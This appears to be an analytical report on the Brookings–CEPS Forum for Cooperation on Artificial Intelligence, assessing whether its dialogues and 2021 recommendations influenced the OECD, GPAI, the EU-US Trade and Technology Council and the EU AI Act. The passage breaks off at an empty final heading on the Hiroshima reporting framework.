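# The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence: its influence on the OECD, the Global Partnership on AI and governments

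## What the forum is and how its influence can be judged

The Forum for Cooperation on Artificial Intelligence (FCAI) is a series of closed meetings on AI policy run jointly by two think tanks, the Brookings Institution in Washington and the Centre for European Policy Studies (CEPS) in Brussels. The participants are people from companies, universities and civil society, along with officials of seven governments: the US, the UK, the European Union (EU), Canada, Japan, Australia and Singapore. The think tanks also publish reports and recommendations that draw on the meetings. FCAI has no decision-making power, so it can affect policy only through the people who attend the meetings or read the reports.

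Diplomats call this kind of meeting a track 1.5 dialogue. Track 1 talks are between officials, and track 2 talks include no serving officials. Track 1.5 talks bring serving officials together with outside experts, and nobody negotiates. The usual argument for unofficial talks is that participants can try out ideas before their governments have a position on them. Brookings' *From Geneva AI security and US-China dialogue* makes this argument for the institution's track 2 talks with Tsinghua University in Beijing. FCAI offers the same freedom, but some of its participants return to the ministries that will make the decisions.

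### Founding and membership

The preface to *Strengthening international cooperation on AI* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2021) says that Brookings and CEPS established FCAI in 2019, and it counts the forum's roundtables from June 2020. The date of the first roundtable is the one that matters for a study of influence. *Network architecture for global AI policy* (Kerry, Meltzer and colleagues, 2025) fits that date well enough, since it mentions roundtables held "for almost five years" and came out four years and eight months after June 2020.

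The organisers of Forum Europe's *International AI Summit 2023* name Cameron Kerry, Joshua Meltzer and Andrea Renda as FCAI's founders in the event listing. An event listing is weak evidence, but the same three names come first in the 2021 report's author list. Kerry had been general counsel and acting secretary of the US Department of Commerce. Meltzer was a former Australian diplomat and trade negotiator who in 2021 sat on two Australian government advisory bodies, one on data and one on the country's AI plan. Renda runs CEPS's work on regulation and the digital economy. Brookings now lists the co-leaders as Kerry, Renda and Elham Tabassi, who came from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Andrew Wyckoff, formerly of the OECD, has co-written FCAI's papers since 2025.

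The forum began as a transatlantic dialogue among Canada, the EU, the UK and the US, and quickly took in Australia, Japan and Singapore. Brookings' *Strengthening international cooperation on artificial intelligence*, a February 2021 paper with nearly the same title as the later report, already lists the three newcomers but omits the UK, presumably by mistake. According to Kerry and colleagues, the seven governments represent almost half of world GDP. Five of them also meet in the G7, the group of large industrial democracies in which the EU takes part. Officials who meet at FCAI therefore have many other occasions to exchange ideas, which makes it harder to attribute a result to any one occasion.

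### One dialogue from briefing to publication

The forum's working method is easiest to follow in the April 2026 dialogue, because *New tools for mapping a fragmented AI governance landscape* (Tanner, Belle and colleagues, 2026) includes both the briefing and the summary.

The subject was *Decoding AI Governance*, a draft report from outside the forum. Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies and civil society groups, was asking for comments on it. The draft contains three tools for sorting the growing number of AI laws, standards and codes. A "stack" arranges them by level of abstraction and grew from eight layers in 2020 to 15 by 2025. A "map" plots them against themes such as transparency and safety. A scheme of "anchors and hooks" traces which instruments serve as a foundation for others and which build on them.

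Before the meeting, participants received a guide that explained the three tools and listed questions for discussion. These included which layers of the stack the drafters should add or merge, and which three instruments act as anchors now or should do so. At the meeting, the drafters gave a short presentation, followed by a discussion under the Chatham House Rule, which lets participants use what they hear but not attribute it to a speaker or an institution.

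Tanner and colleagues then wrote a summary without names. In it, "one government official" describes a hands-off approach in which officials refresh policy about every six months. Participants disagreed over whether technical standards should contain human rights requirements, and the summary gives the arguments on both sides but not who held them. Brookings published the guide, the reading list and the summary on 17 July 2026, nearly twelve weeks after the date Brookings gives for the meeting. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026), the write-up of the next dialogue on 23 July, came out on 11 August, less than three weeks after that dialogue.

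### Number of meetings, topics and publications

FCAI had held at least 31 dialogues by the end of July 2026. This unofficial count adds the April and July meetings to Brookings' numbered list, which reaches 29 with the meeting of 31 March 2026. The July briefing guide refers to the April discussion of anchors and hooks as the previous dialogue, so there were no other meetings between the two.

The list clearly misdates meeting 24, which it places on 15 November 2025 instead of in 2024. The entry stands between meetings of October 2024 and February 2025. The topic was AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, "ahead of" the first meeting of their international network in San Francisco. Kerry and colleagues date the announcement of that network to November 2024. Also, 15 November 2025 was a Saturday, while all but one of the other listed meetings fell on weekdays.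 The exception is dated 26 April 2026, a Sunday. That date is doubtful too, but there is no evidence here to correct it.

With number 24 in its proper place, the forum met four times in each of the years 2023, 2024 and 2025. It had started faster: CEPS (2021), in *FCAI publishes progress report*, counted nine roundtables in the first 16 months. The early ones compared national policies and looked at research and technical standards. Later topics range more widely:

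- the checks that the EU's AI Act requires before a product is sold, and Canada's AI bill (October 2022)
- generative AI (May 2023)
- national AI strategies in Africa (February 2024) and Latin America (February 2025)
- safety institutes (May and November 2024)
- "sovereign" AI, meaning a country's efforts to control its own systems (July 2025)
- the electricity and water that data centres use (November 2025)
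- the uneven spread of AI's economic gains (March 2026)

Several sessions were about an official process, and in those the officials probably informed the experts at least as much as the experts informed them.

The publications are few for six years of meetings. The October 2021 progress report made 15 recommendations, including some on regulation, standards and joint research. *AI cooperation on the ground* (Brookings, 2022), a working paper on joint research, took up the last of the 15 after a roundtable on 10 February 2022. In a February 2025 paper, Kerry and colleagues defended a networked form of AI governance against proposals for a central body. The 2026 briefings, which include a guide and a summary for each dialogue, are the most detailed public account of the meetings. FCAI has also held open events. Officials from Australia, Canada and the United States joined the panel at the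 launch of the 2021 report, according to Brookings' *Why international cooperation matters in the development of artificial intelligence strategies*. In October 2025, the forum convened a day-long Brookings conference on American AI exports and other countries' responses.

### Funding

Technology companies donate to both Brookings and CEPS. In the 2021 report, Brookings disclosed Amazon, Apple, Facebook, Google, IBM, Microsoft and Salesforce as donors. The list also includes Deloitte, McKinsey, Mastercard, the University of Pennsylvania, the World Bank, the US Department of State and the US National Science Foundation. CEPS named Facebook, Google and Microsoft as donor members. The 2025 paper lists Meta (Facebook's parent company) and Microsoft as donors to Brookings, and Google, Meta and Microsoft for CEPS. In the write-up of the July 2026 dialogue, Tanner and colleagues describe Amazon,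 Google, Meta and Microsoft as "general, unrestricted donors" to Brookings. These are all gifts to the institutes, and none of the statements gives a budget for FCAI itself.

Each disclosure includes an assurance that the findings "are not influenced by any donation", which outsiders cannot test. The companies on the list have an interest in how governments regulate AI, and readers may want to bear that in mind when FCAI argues for lower barriers between national rules. The State Department was also listed in 2021, which means that one of the governments FCAI advises was paying one of its hosts. Where FCAI's text and American policy agree, either could therefore have influenced the other.

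### The official bodies

Four official efforts come up again and again in FCAI's work.

The OECD AI Principles are a non-binding recommendation on trustworthy AI. The governments of the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy democracies, adopted them in May 2019 and later revised them. The principles go back to a proposal Japan made to G7 ministers in 2016, and the larger G20 later based a declaration on them.

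The Global Partnership on AI (GPAI) started in 2020 with 15 members, after two years of preparation in the G7. It brought experts and officials together to work on putting the OECD's principles into practice. In 2024 it combined with the OECD's AI work to form what Kerry and colleagues describe as an integrated partnership of 44 governments.

The EU and the US set up the Trade and Technology Council (TTC) in 2021 as a forum for ministers and senior officials. Its AI work covered shared definitions, approaches to risk and priorities for technical standards.

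Japan launched the Hiroshima process, the G7's response to generative AI, during its G7 presidency in 2023. The process led to a voluntary code of conduct for AI developers late that year. Companies report how they apply the code through the Hiroshima reporting framework, a questionnaire that the OECD runs. A revised version of the questionnaire appeared in May 2026.

### Three tests of influence

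Think tanks make so many recommendations, and governments so many decisions, that some will match by chance or because the people involved had read the same documents. To claim that FCAI influenced a decision, one needs to know whether its proposal came first, whether any record connects the two, and whether the decision would probably have been made anyway.

Timing is the easiest to check, and it already rules out some claims of influence. Governments adopted the OECD AI Principles a year before the first FCAI roundtable, so FCAI can have affected only their revision and use. For the TTC, the conclusion depends on when it began. Kerry and colleagues (2025) say 2022, after the progress report of October 2021, but the German Marshall Fund (2024) dates its inaugural meeting to September 2021, with AI standards already a key area of cooperation. The report came out a month too late to have put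 standards on that agenda. Conversations at the previous year's roundtables might have helped to do so, but that claim needs different evidence. Dates of formal adoption can also mislead, because officials often settle a text months before ministers sign it. An early draft, where one exists, makes a better comparison.

A citation in an official document, a set of minutes, or a statement by an official who was there could link a proposal to a decision. A signed submission is weaker evidence, but still useful. In June 2020 Meltzer, Kerry and their Brookings colleague Alex Engler sent the European Commission a comment on its white paper on AI. Brookings (2020) published the comment, so readers can compare it with the law the Commission proposed the next year and see what changed.

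An FCAI roundtable produces no such paper. Under the Chatham House Rule, an official may use an idea from the discussion in a draft but may not tell colleagues which participant it came from, so the format hides evidence of the influence its organisers hope for. For dialogues 15 to 29, the public list gives only a date, a title and a few sentences each, without naming those who attended. The 2026 summaries are much fuller but don't name participants either. The missing records leave influence unproven, but they don't show that there was none. Much of the available testimony also comes from FCAI's own leaders, who have a reason to think well of it, so testimony from an official with no stake in the forum should count for more.

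People with the same facts may disagree on the last question, whether the decision would have come anyway. One example is the risk-based approach, in which legal duties grow with the harm that a use of AI could do. The European Commission's white paper proposed special rules for "high-risk" AI in February 2020, four months before FCAI first met, so the EU could have later passed a law on those lines without FCAI. The adoption of an idea that was already common is rarely good evidence of FCAI's influence. Stronger evidence would be an odd phrase or an unusual choice of project that appeared first in an FCAI paper, then in an official text, and nowhere else in the meantime.

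At the April 2026 dialogue, participants suggested linking several OECD resources (its database of national policies, its catalogue of tools and the Hiroshima reporting framework) and aligning them with the layers of the "stack". If the OECD does this in 2027, the timing would be consistent with FCAI influence, and the summary by Tanner and colleagues would show that someone raised the idea at FCAI, but not who. The OECD may also have already been working towards this, since some participants mentioned the work of an existing OECD expert group in the same connection.

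## The 2021 and 2022 recommendations compared with later decisions

FCAI's October 2021 progress report is the easiest of its publications to compare with later policy, because it ends with 15 numbered recommendations. Kerry and colleagues addressed nearly all of them to the seven FCAI governments, and thought those governments could at least start on eight in the short term. They wrote the list after roundtables and interviews with participants, so some recommendations may describe what officials were already planning.

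In the table, "weak" means that FCAI backed work others had already begun. "Possible" means that the timing and subject fit but no document connects the recommendation to the later decision. Where the table has "unknown", governments may well have acted.

| No. | What FCAI asked for | Body named | What has happened since | Link to FCAI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Consider international cooperation when drafting national AI policy | None | EU aligned its definition of AI with the OECD's; later US and EU conduct is less clear | None shown |
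| 2 | Refine a common approach to responsible AI | GPAI | G7 agreed principles and a code of conduct in 2023 | None shown |
| 3 | Agree on a common definition of AI | OECD expert groups | OECD revised its definition in 2023; EU law uses nearly the same words | Weak |
| 4 | Agree on the outlines of a risk-based approach | None | EU and US agreed a roadmap and shared terms | Weak |
| 5 | Agree on uses of AI to prohibit | None | EU law bans some uses; no joint list known | None shown |
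| 6 | Cooperate by sector, starting with fields such as health, transport and finance | Sector regulators | Unknown | Unknown |
| 7 | Create a joint platform for regulatory experiments | OECD's AI observatory, GPAI | EU has its own scheme; OECD database covers AI policy in general | None shown |
| 8 | Exchange practices on government use of AI | None | Unknown | Unknown |
| 9 | Cooperate on oversight and auditing | None | Unknown | Unknown |
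| 10 | Study how data rules affect AI; fund privacy-enhancing technologies | None | US-UK prize challenges | Possible |
| 11 | Develop standards step by step, with a database of those in preparation | Standards bodies | Unknown | Unknown |
| 12 | Encourage Chinese participation in industry-led standards work | Standards bodies | Unknown | Unknown |
| 13 | Extend trade rules on standards to AI services | World Trade Organization | Some trade deals cover cooperation on AI standards | None shown |
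| 14 | Pay for wider participation in standards work | Standards bodies | Unknown | Unknown |
| 15 | Set criteria for large joint research projects | None; FCAI would draft a roadmap | EU-US research arrangement of 2023 | Possible |

### A common definition of AI

Governments have come closest to carrying out recommendation 3, which called for a shared definition of AI. In 2021 the seven governments each defined it differently. Canada's definition covered tasks that would "ordinarily require biological brainpower", and a US defence law offered several definitions, including systems "designed to think or act like a human". Kerry and colleagues wanted one broad, technology-neutral definition, meaning one that does not depend on a particular method such as machine learning. They argued that a narrow definition would date quickly and be easier to game. They also thought agreement would be much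 harder once each government had finished its own law.

FCAI held a discussion on definitions of AI and endorsed the OECD's work instead of writing its own definition. It referred readers to a definition from an OECD expert group and observed that the European Commission's draft AI Act was already largely in line with that definition.

The OECD's governing council revised its definition of an AI system on 8 November 2023, according to the background note to the OECD's *Recommendation on Artificial Intelligence* (2019). The EU passed the AI Act the following year, and the European Commission's *Article 3* page has the final wording of the Act's definition. The main elements compare as follows.

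| Element | OECD before the revision | EU draft, 2021 | OECD, November 2023 | EU AI Act, 2024 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| What AI is | "machine-based system" | "software" using listed techniques | "machine-based system" | "machine-based system" |
| Its objectives | "human-defined" | "human-defined" | "explicit or implicit" | "explicit or implicit" |
| "Content" among its outputs | No | Yes | Yes | Yes |
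| What it influences | "real or virtual environments" | "the environments they interact with" | "physical or virtual environments" | "physical or virtual environments" |
| Adaptiveness after deployment | No | No | Yes | Yes |

The two final texts also share a longer phrase, that a system "infers, from the input it receives, how to generate outputs". The EU and the OECD seem to have borrowed from each other. The EU replaced "software" and its list of techniques with the OECD's older term "machine-based system", which brought the law closer to the technology-neutral wording FCAI had asked for. The OECD added "content", a word that had been in the EU draft since 2021.

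In *Updates to the OECD's definition of an AI system explained*, the OECD gave reasons for each change. "Content" makes clear that the definition covers generative AI. "Implicit" objectives allow for systems such as ChatGPT, which acquire some of their objectives in training rather than from a programmer. The OECD also wanted to align its definition with regulation under way in places including the EU and Japan. Member countries decided to revise the definition urgently, before finishing their wider review of the AI Principles. The explanation does not mention FCAI.

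EU legislators wrote that the definition of an AI system should be "closely aligned with the work of international organisations" (European Commission, *Recital 12*). The OECD (2024) reported to its ministers that the AI Act and the Council of Europe's AI convention were among the texts that had adopted its updated definition.

FCAI's proposal came two years before the revision, so it passes the test of timing, but it does badly on the other two tests. The OECD had the definition, the experts and the procedure before FCAI took up the subject, and the arrival of generative AI gave it a reason to revise the text anyway. Officials may have found it useful to compare definitions at an FCAI roundtable, but the outcome is unlikely to have depended on that.

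By the end of 2023 the seven governments more or less agreed on the definition of an AI system. Australia, Canada, Japan, the UK and the US belong to the OECD, Singapore had signed up to its AI Principles as a non-member, and the EU was about to put the definition into law. The governments could still apply it differently in practice. The European Commission's *Commission guidelines on the definition of an artificial intelligence system* (2025) warn against applying the definition mechanically and note that only the EU's Court of Justice can interpret it authoritatively, but the court's interpretation would not bind Canada or Japan.

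### The risk-based approach and the Trade and Technology Council

Under Recommendation 4, governments would settle which risks to consider, whether to sort AI systems into classes, and what kind of assessment each class needs. Kerry and colleagues recognised that most of the seven governments had already endorsed the general idea, but the governments differed over how to apply it. The EU's draft law had four levels of risk and would have banned AI systems at the highest level. The US relied more on existing regulators and on a voluntary framework that NIST was still writing.

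The TTC was the obvious place to work on that difference. According to a Transatlantic Leadership Network (2022) brief on the council's early work, the two sides promised to uphold the OECD's recommendation, discuss tools for measuring whether AI is trustworthy, and study AI's effect on the workforce. They also opposed uses of AI that violate human rights, with China's "social scoring" of citizens as the target. They made these promises at the council's first meeting, before FCAI's report.

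The main result was a joint roadmap on trustworthy AI and risk management, which the EU and US published in December 2022. It planned work on common terms, technical standards and the tracking of risks. A first list of shared terms followed in May 2023. This is close to what FCAI wanted, but the roadmap did not include a common classification of risks, and each side kept its own system.

FCAI's report came out 14 months before the roadmap, early enough to influence it, but the known meetings provide little evidence that it did. The Commission announced on 7 October that it intended to issue a statement at the ministers' meeting of 5 December, and the Council of the European Union's *Draft EU-US Joint Statement of the EU-US Trade and Technology Council* (2022) is dated 18 November. According to Brookings, FCAI discussed the year's developments at the TTC on 7 December, two days after the ministers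 had met, so participants could only react. The public list of dialogues begins with the 15th, in October 2022, so FCAI may have discussed the TTC earlier, when it could still have had influence.

A formal role for CEPS or Brookings in the TTC's consultations with outside groups would be much better evidence of FCAI's influence than similar wording, but there is no evidence of one here. The council's sixth ministerial meeting, in April 2024, was its last before the US administration changed in January 2025. FCAI probably made any contribution on risk before then.

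### Joint research on climate and privacy

In recommendation 15, FCAI proposed international projects larger than the usual research grant would support. Kerry and colleagues took as models CERN (the European particle physics laboratory), the Human Genome Project and the International Space Station. A project should address a global problem, need the pooled resources of several governments, and produce results that poorer countries could use too. It was also meant to help with regulation, because officials who disagree about explainability or risk in the abstract might agree more easily if they had to run a shared system. Kerry and colleagues paraphrase one participant's complaint that people in international discussions talk a lot about cooperation but need to show some.

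At the roundtable of 10 February 2022, participants considered climate change, public health, economic measurement and privacy-enhancing technologies, which let several parties analyse data together without revealing the underlying records. The working paper that followed, Brookings' *AI cooperation on the ground*, recommended two priorities: using AI to monitor and manage climate change, and developing privacy-enhancing technologies faster. The paper was public by 7 November 2022, when an online library listed it as *Global AI cooperation on the ground*.

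Neither FCAI's roundtable nor the 2022 paper can have been the source of the joint US-UK prize challenges for privacy-enhancing technologies, though the challenges may look like a success for the privacy proposal. The UK government's *At Summit for Democracy, the United Kingdom and the United States Announce* confirms that the two governments announced the challenges in December 2021, two months before the roundtable. The White House (2023) announced the winners on 31 March 2023.

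The 2021 report is harder to rule out as an influence on the challenges. Its recommendation 10 urged the seven governments to include "privacy preserving computation" in their AI research budgets and suggested it as a subject for joint projects. Nadine Dorries, the British minister who helped launch the challenges in 2022, knew of the report because she had spoken at its launch.

However, two months is a short time to read a recommendation and agree a programme with another government. Officials also explained the competition in other ways. Science|Business' *US and UK launch research prize for 'privacy enhancing technology'* traced it to the Summit for Democracy, where the worry was that modern data techniques favour authoritarian states. In announcing the partnership, the UK government linked it to the New Atlantic Charter, a statement of shared aims the two countries signed in June 2021.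 The challenges were also much narrower than FCAI's plan. They dealt with money laundering and public health emergencies, and EU teams generally needed a lead partner in the US or UK.

The evidence for FCAI's influence is stronger for the EU-US arrangement on AI for the public good of January 2023, which provided for joint research in five fields: extreme weather and climate forecasting, emergency response, health, electricity grids and agriculture. The 2022 paper came first, both parties were FCAI governments, and climate was one of the paper's two priorities. But climate was a common choice, and officials looking for a joint research topic in 2022 did not need FCAI to suggest it. Kerry and colleagues had noted in 2021 that a GPAI working group was pursuing AI for climate action, and GPAI's *Climate Change and AI* also called for more international cooperation on the subject. Minutes or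 a draft citing the FCAI paper would be stronger evidence of its influence.

### A shared platform for regulatory sandboxes

A regulatory sandbox is a supervised trial in which a company tests a product against the rules before or during its release. By 2021 data protection authorities in the UK, Norway and France had sandboxes for AI that uses personal data, and the US consumer finance regulator could suspend certain rules for up to two years during a test. Because such trials take staff and expertise, Recommendation 7 proposed that governments keep a joint record of their trials and, where possible, run some together. If they also aligned their criteria, a company might go through the process in one country and use the results in others. Kerry and colleagues compared this with the work of the OECD's AI Policy Observatory, which they thought the OECD could expand.

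The observatory has grown, and by January 2024 its database held 1,020 policy initiatives from 70 jurisdictions, searchable by country and type of policy. The OECD surveys national contacts twice a year, but it began doing so in 2020, before FCAI made its proposal. A list of policies is also only part of what FCAI wanted. A regulator designing a trial also needs to know what others tested, what went wrong and what they would do differently.

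The EU has gone further, though only for its own members. Article 57 of the AI Act, as passed in 2024, requires each member state to set up at least one AI sandbox, alone or jointly, and national authorities must report on the results. The Commission must build a single online interface for information about the sandboxes. This resembles FCAI's platform on a smaller scale, but the Commission's draft of April 2021, six months before FCAI's report, already provided for pooling experience through annual reports with good practices and lessons learned.

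### Consulting partners before acting at home

Recommendation 1 asked each government to commit to working with the others before it adopted AI rules. The model was Canada, which had written international cooperation into its guidance on assessing new regulations. Governments would make individual declarations first and a joint one later. The request was modest and needed no new institution.

EU legislators did what FCAI wanted when they worked on the definition of AI, because they took account of an international text while they could still change their own. Two decisions of 2026 are harder to reconcile with FCAI's recommendations. Lawfare reported in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) that on 12 June the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic, an American AI developer, to withdraw its two most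 advanced models. The models returned on 1 July. Export controls restrict what foreigners may obtain, so the other six governments had an interest in the decision. The measure lasted less than three weeks, which probably left little time to consult them, though officials may have talked privately.

The EU's decision was slower and more public. An amendment to the AI Act, in force since 27 July 2026, postponed the duties for high-risk systems to December 2027 and August 2028, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). Foreign governments could follow the bill and comment on it. This was less than the consultation FCAI asked for, but closer to it than an emergency order. Neither case shows that officials considered recommendation 1. Governments tend to consult when they have time and expect to gain from it, and a general promise made in 2021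 would probably not have changed either decision.

### Prohibitions, trade rules and FCAI's own review

Recommendation 5 seems to have produced little joint action. It asked the seven governments to agree on "redlines", uses of AI that all of them would prohibit, beginning with one such as generalised social scoring by governments. The EU had proposed a ban on this in April 2021, and the EU and US had opposed it together at the TTC that September. Although FCAI started where agreement was easiest, no list agreed by all seven governments is known to have followed. The AI Act's prohibitions bind only those who come under EU law. Kerry and colleagues had foreseen part of the problem, since they made agreement on redlines depend on first agreeing about risk and responsible AI.

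Progress on responsible AI, the subject of recommendation 2, came mostly through the G7's Hiroshima process. Digital Policy Alert's *G7 action plan for promoting global interoperability between tools for trustworthy AI* records that on 7 September 2023 ministers announced plans for the process's guiding principles and code of conduct. Australia and Singapore are not G7 members, so this was not an agreement among all seven FCAI participants either.

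Recommendation 13 was to extend to services the World Trade Organization rules that encourage governments to base their technical regulations on international standards. These rules cover only goods, and much AI is sold as a service. FCAI wanted to extend them first in smaller trade agreements and then worldwide. Meltzer (2023) pointed to AI provisions in the trade agreement between New Zealand and the UK and in the Digital Economy Partnership Agreement, whose founding members include Singapore. These provisions aim at cooperation on matters such as AI standards, whereas FCAI wanted a binding rule. Trade agreements had also started to address AI before FCAI made its recommendation, as Kerry and colleagues acknowledged in 2021.

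FCAI reviewed its own record once, at the dialogue of 7 December 2022, where participants discussed the 2021 recommendations and, according to Brookings, "went over progress". No published result of that discussion is known. An account of it might have shown which proposals officials had used and which they had ignored.

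## Shared people, meetings and ideas with the OECD and GPAI

Several of FCAI's leaders have worked for the OECD or advise it, so they could pass an idea to it without any official text recording it. Their biographies show who had access to whom, and roughly when, but not what they said to each other.

### Careers and advisory posts

Andrew Wyckoff mostly brings knowledge from the OECD to FCAI. According to the OECD's *Andrew Wyckoff* page, he joined the organisation in 1995, ran its science, technology and innovation directorate for more than ten years, and retired in July 2023. He therefore led the directorate when governments adopted the AI Principles in 2019 and when the OECD took on GPAI's secretariat in 2020. Brookings, on its own *Andrew Wyckoff* page, credits him with overseeing the creation of the OECD's working party on AI. He can still pass FCAI's ideas to former colleagues, but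 he no longer has authority over their work.

As NIST's chief AI advisor, Elham Tabassi guided the writing of its AI Risk Management Framework, released in 2023. Brookings (2025) announced her appointment on 30 January of that year. Since she has left NIST, she is more likely to bring its thinking to FCAI than to take FCAI's ideas to NIST. She could carry ideas both ways between FCAI and the OECD, whose *Elham Tabassi* page lists her in four expert groups, on risk and accountability, incidents, AI futures and investment. The page still lists her as a government member, so she probably joined the groups while at NIST.

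Andrea Renda has been in the best position to take ideas from FCAI to the OECD. AI World's *Andrea Renda*, a biography from about the end of 2023, names him as co-chair of the OECD's expert group on AI risk. The OECD's *Expert Group on AI Risk & Accountability* page lists him alongside two others, from IKEA and a German engineering association. He may have given up the post since. Under the OECD's *Guidelines for ONE AI members* (2024), co-chairs guide a group's work and outputs, but the groups are advisory and take no official decisions, so governments can remove an idea that a co-chair gets into a draft.

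Renda also sat on the EU's High-Level Expert Group on AI, which finished its work in mid-2020, just as FCAI was starting, so this link probably brought EU thinking into FCAI. His post as director of the Trade and Technology Dialogue matters more for the question of FCAI's influence. This three-year, EU-funded project supported all ten working groups of the TTC, so one of FCAI's founders had a formal role in supporting the council's work. He did not hold the post on FCAI's behalf, and it is unclear whether he took it up before the TTC's AI roadmap of December 2022. The dates of FCAI's meetings gave little reason to think the forum had influenced the TTC, but Renda's post makes some influence more plausible than the texts alone would suggest.

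Joshua Meltzer's official roles concern data more than AI. Melbourne Law School's *Dr Joshua Meltzer* lists him as a member of Australia's National Data Advisory Council. He also belongs to an OECD expert community on "data free flow with trust", the policy of letting data cross borders under agreed safeguards, according to The International Risk Podcast's *Joshua P. Meltzer*. In these roles, he could have shared FCAI's views on data rules with officials and told FCAI what he heard from them.

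The officials who attend FCAI probably matter more than any of its leaders. According to GPAI's concept note for its merger with the OECD's AI work (GPAI, 2024), Japan, the UK and the US then sat on GPAI's steering committee and, with Canada and the EU, on the bureau that leads the OECD's AI working party. An official from one of these governments could have heard an idea at FCAI and raised it at the OECD a week later. Without attendance lists, outsiders can't tell whether the same officials attended both FCAI and OECD meetings.

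### A comparison of AI rules from Montreal

On 10 March 2023, FCAI discussed *A Comparative Framework for AI Regulatory Policy* (2023), a report that FCAI's own leaders had helped to shape. It compares the approaches of Canada, China, the EU, the UK and the US. The report is by CEIMIA, the Montreal centre that supports some of GPAI's expert groups, and appears to be one of the centre's own projects rather than GPAI's.

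Three Oxford researchers wrote the report with a CEIMIA colleague. Kerry, Meltzer and Renda sat on its 12-member steering committee in a personal capacity. The other members included a Canadian official, a British official, a Chinese academic, and staff of DeepMind and Amazon's cloud business. Committee members suggested topics for the comparison, and the researchers showed them the list of policy documents so they could add to it.

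The researchers chose seven categories, including the definition of AI, the approach to risk, and monitoring and enforcement. They found that the EU and Canada were planning general laws with graded duties, while the UK and the US left more to each sector's regulators. China had general ethical guidance and binding rules for particular technologies. FCAI had made recommendations on definitions, risk and oversight in 2021, but almost anyone comparing AI laws would have included those subjects.

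FCAI's leaders advised on the research for the CEIMIA report, and the forum then discussed it with officials and other experts. This is the clearest documented case of the leaders working with an institution close to GPAI. But CEIMIA is a support centre, and GPAI's member governments didn't commission or adopt the report.

### GPAI's merger with the OECD

Wyckoff described GPAI's history in Brookings' *A new institution for governing AI?* (20 September 2024). Canada first proposed an international panel on AI modelled on the UN's climate panel. The US stayed out until 2020, when it joined partly to shape the new body and to isolate China. It also had the name changed, because the Trump administration wanted no association with the climate panel.

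Canada held the G7 presidency in 2018 and France in 2019, not in 2017 and 2018 as Wyckoff writes. Later in the article, he correctly dates the French summit to 2019. Kerry and colleagues, including Wyckoff, repeated the mistake in 2025. The mistake does not affect his argument that GPAI had trouble with its structure, budget and mission. The concept note that GPAI members had approved in June deals with the same three matters.

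| | Wyckoff's diagnosis | GPAI's plan for the merged body |
|---|---|---|
| Structure | Centres in Montreal and Paris ran the expert work, and other members felt that Canada and France were in control | All members decide by consensus on an equal footing; the centres keep seats but have no decision-making power |
| Budget | Contributions were minimal, voluntary or in kind, and staff turnover was high | The OECD's core budget pays for most of the secretariat; members outside the OECD pay €20,000 a year at first, compared with €54,000 before |
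| Mission | Experts expected to recommend policy, but governments wanted practical tools | Governments approve one programme of work; experts may run other projects under a separate brand |

The two texts are largely consistent on structure and budget. On the mission, GPAI's members proposed a remedy without admitting to any confusion, unsurprisingly for a document that Canada and France had to approve. Wyckoff is much franker, but he leaves out the immediate cause of the merger. The agreement under which the OECD hosted GPAI's secretariat was due to end in December 2023. Talks on a new one failed, and members extended the old one by only six months. A working group then proposed either moving the secretariat out of the OECD or merging GPAI with the OECD's AI work. GPAI's executive council chose the merger on 7 March 2024.

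Wyckoff's article explains the decision to merge GPAI with the OECD but cannot have caused it, because it came out more than six months later. The FCAI dialogue of 2 October 2024 cannot have caused it either, since participants discussed the new partnership three months after its announcement in New Delhi. FCAI's members might have discussed GPAI's future privately in early 2024, but the public list includes no dialogue on it before the decision. Wyckoff's prediction that the OECD will solve GPAI's problems may also reflect his career, since he used to run the OECD directorate responsible for AI.

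### A network or a central body

Wyckoff concluded from GPAI's troubles that the United Nations should bring existing bodies together rather than found a new one. FCAI's leaders had already compared the two approaches for officials on 9 May 2024, in a presentation that Brookings calls a "recipe for global governance". Kerry and colleagues made the full argument for a network in their paper nine months later.

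The argument is that developers don't fully understand what their most advanced models can do, and that the models can change after release. Governments therefore have to revise their rules often, with help from the companies and researchers who know the systems best. No single government or organisation has enough knowledge to do this alone.

Governments also want different things. The US and China compete for leadership in AI, while many poorer countries are more worried about not getting access to it. A smaller group of like-minded governments can act sooner and agree on more than an organisation that includes all these countries, and it can invite others to join later.

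Kerry and colleagues then compare AI governance with the internet, which has no central governing body but separate organisations for its standards, names and numbers. If one is slow or fails, the others can carry on, and where their work overlaps, people can see which approach does better. Their main example is the response to ChatGPT. The White House obtained voluntary commitments from developers, the G7 used them as a basis for the Hiroshima code of conduct, and the OECD developed a way for companies to report on it. By early 2025, 49 governments outside the G7 had joined a group supporting the code.

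UN Secretary-General António Guterres and three founders of OpenAI have instead called for a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check nuclear sites. The best argument for one is that a network cannot compel anybody. Developers can ignore a voluntary code, and where national laws differ, companies can take advantage of the loosest, as Kerry and colleagues acknowledge. An agency backed by a treaty could inspect the most powerful models wherever companies build them. It could also give a say to the many countries outside the G7. And it might reduce the work of reconciling overlapping rules, which some participants in FCAI's own April 2026 dialogue thought was hardest for small organisations and public bodies.

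Kerry and colleagues reply that bureaucracy and geopolitical tension would slow a central body, and that relying on one creates a single point of failure. They have some evidence from the negotiation of the UN's Global Digital Compact of 2024, in which governments did not support a proposal for AI funding managed by the UN secretariat and sidestepped another for a new body to coordinate standards. They also observe that nuclear energy, unlike AI, was not a general-purpose technology, which weakens the comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency. They accept that networks duplicate some work and that the groups around the G7 need more members.

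This argument is good on what governments would agree to but weaker on enforcement. If the US and China will not accept inspections, no treaty agency can inspect their models, but that doesn't make voluntary codes adequate. The GPAI merger also makes the contrast less sharp, because governments combined two overlapping bodies to save money and avoid duplication, and Wyckoff approved. He and his co-authors therefore accept some consolidation, as long as it stops well short of a single world regulator.

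Since 2025 governments have mostly added new bodies. In July 2026 the UN held its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to all 193 member states, and 29 countries signed an agreement to establish a World AI Cooperation Organization that China had proposed. At FCAI's dialogue that month, according to Tanner and colleagues, one speaker thought the UN's most plausible role was to coordinate existing institutions. This is close to what the 2025 paper recommended. But the UN and China had their own reasons for acting, and one would expect there to be many institutions with or without FCAI.

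### The Hiroshima reporting framework

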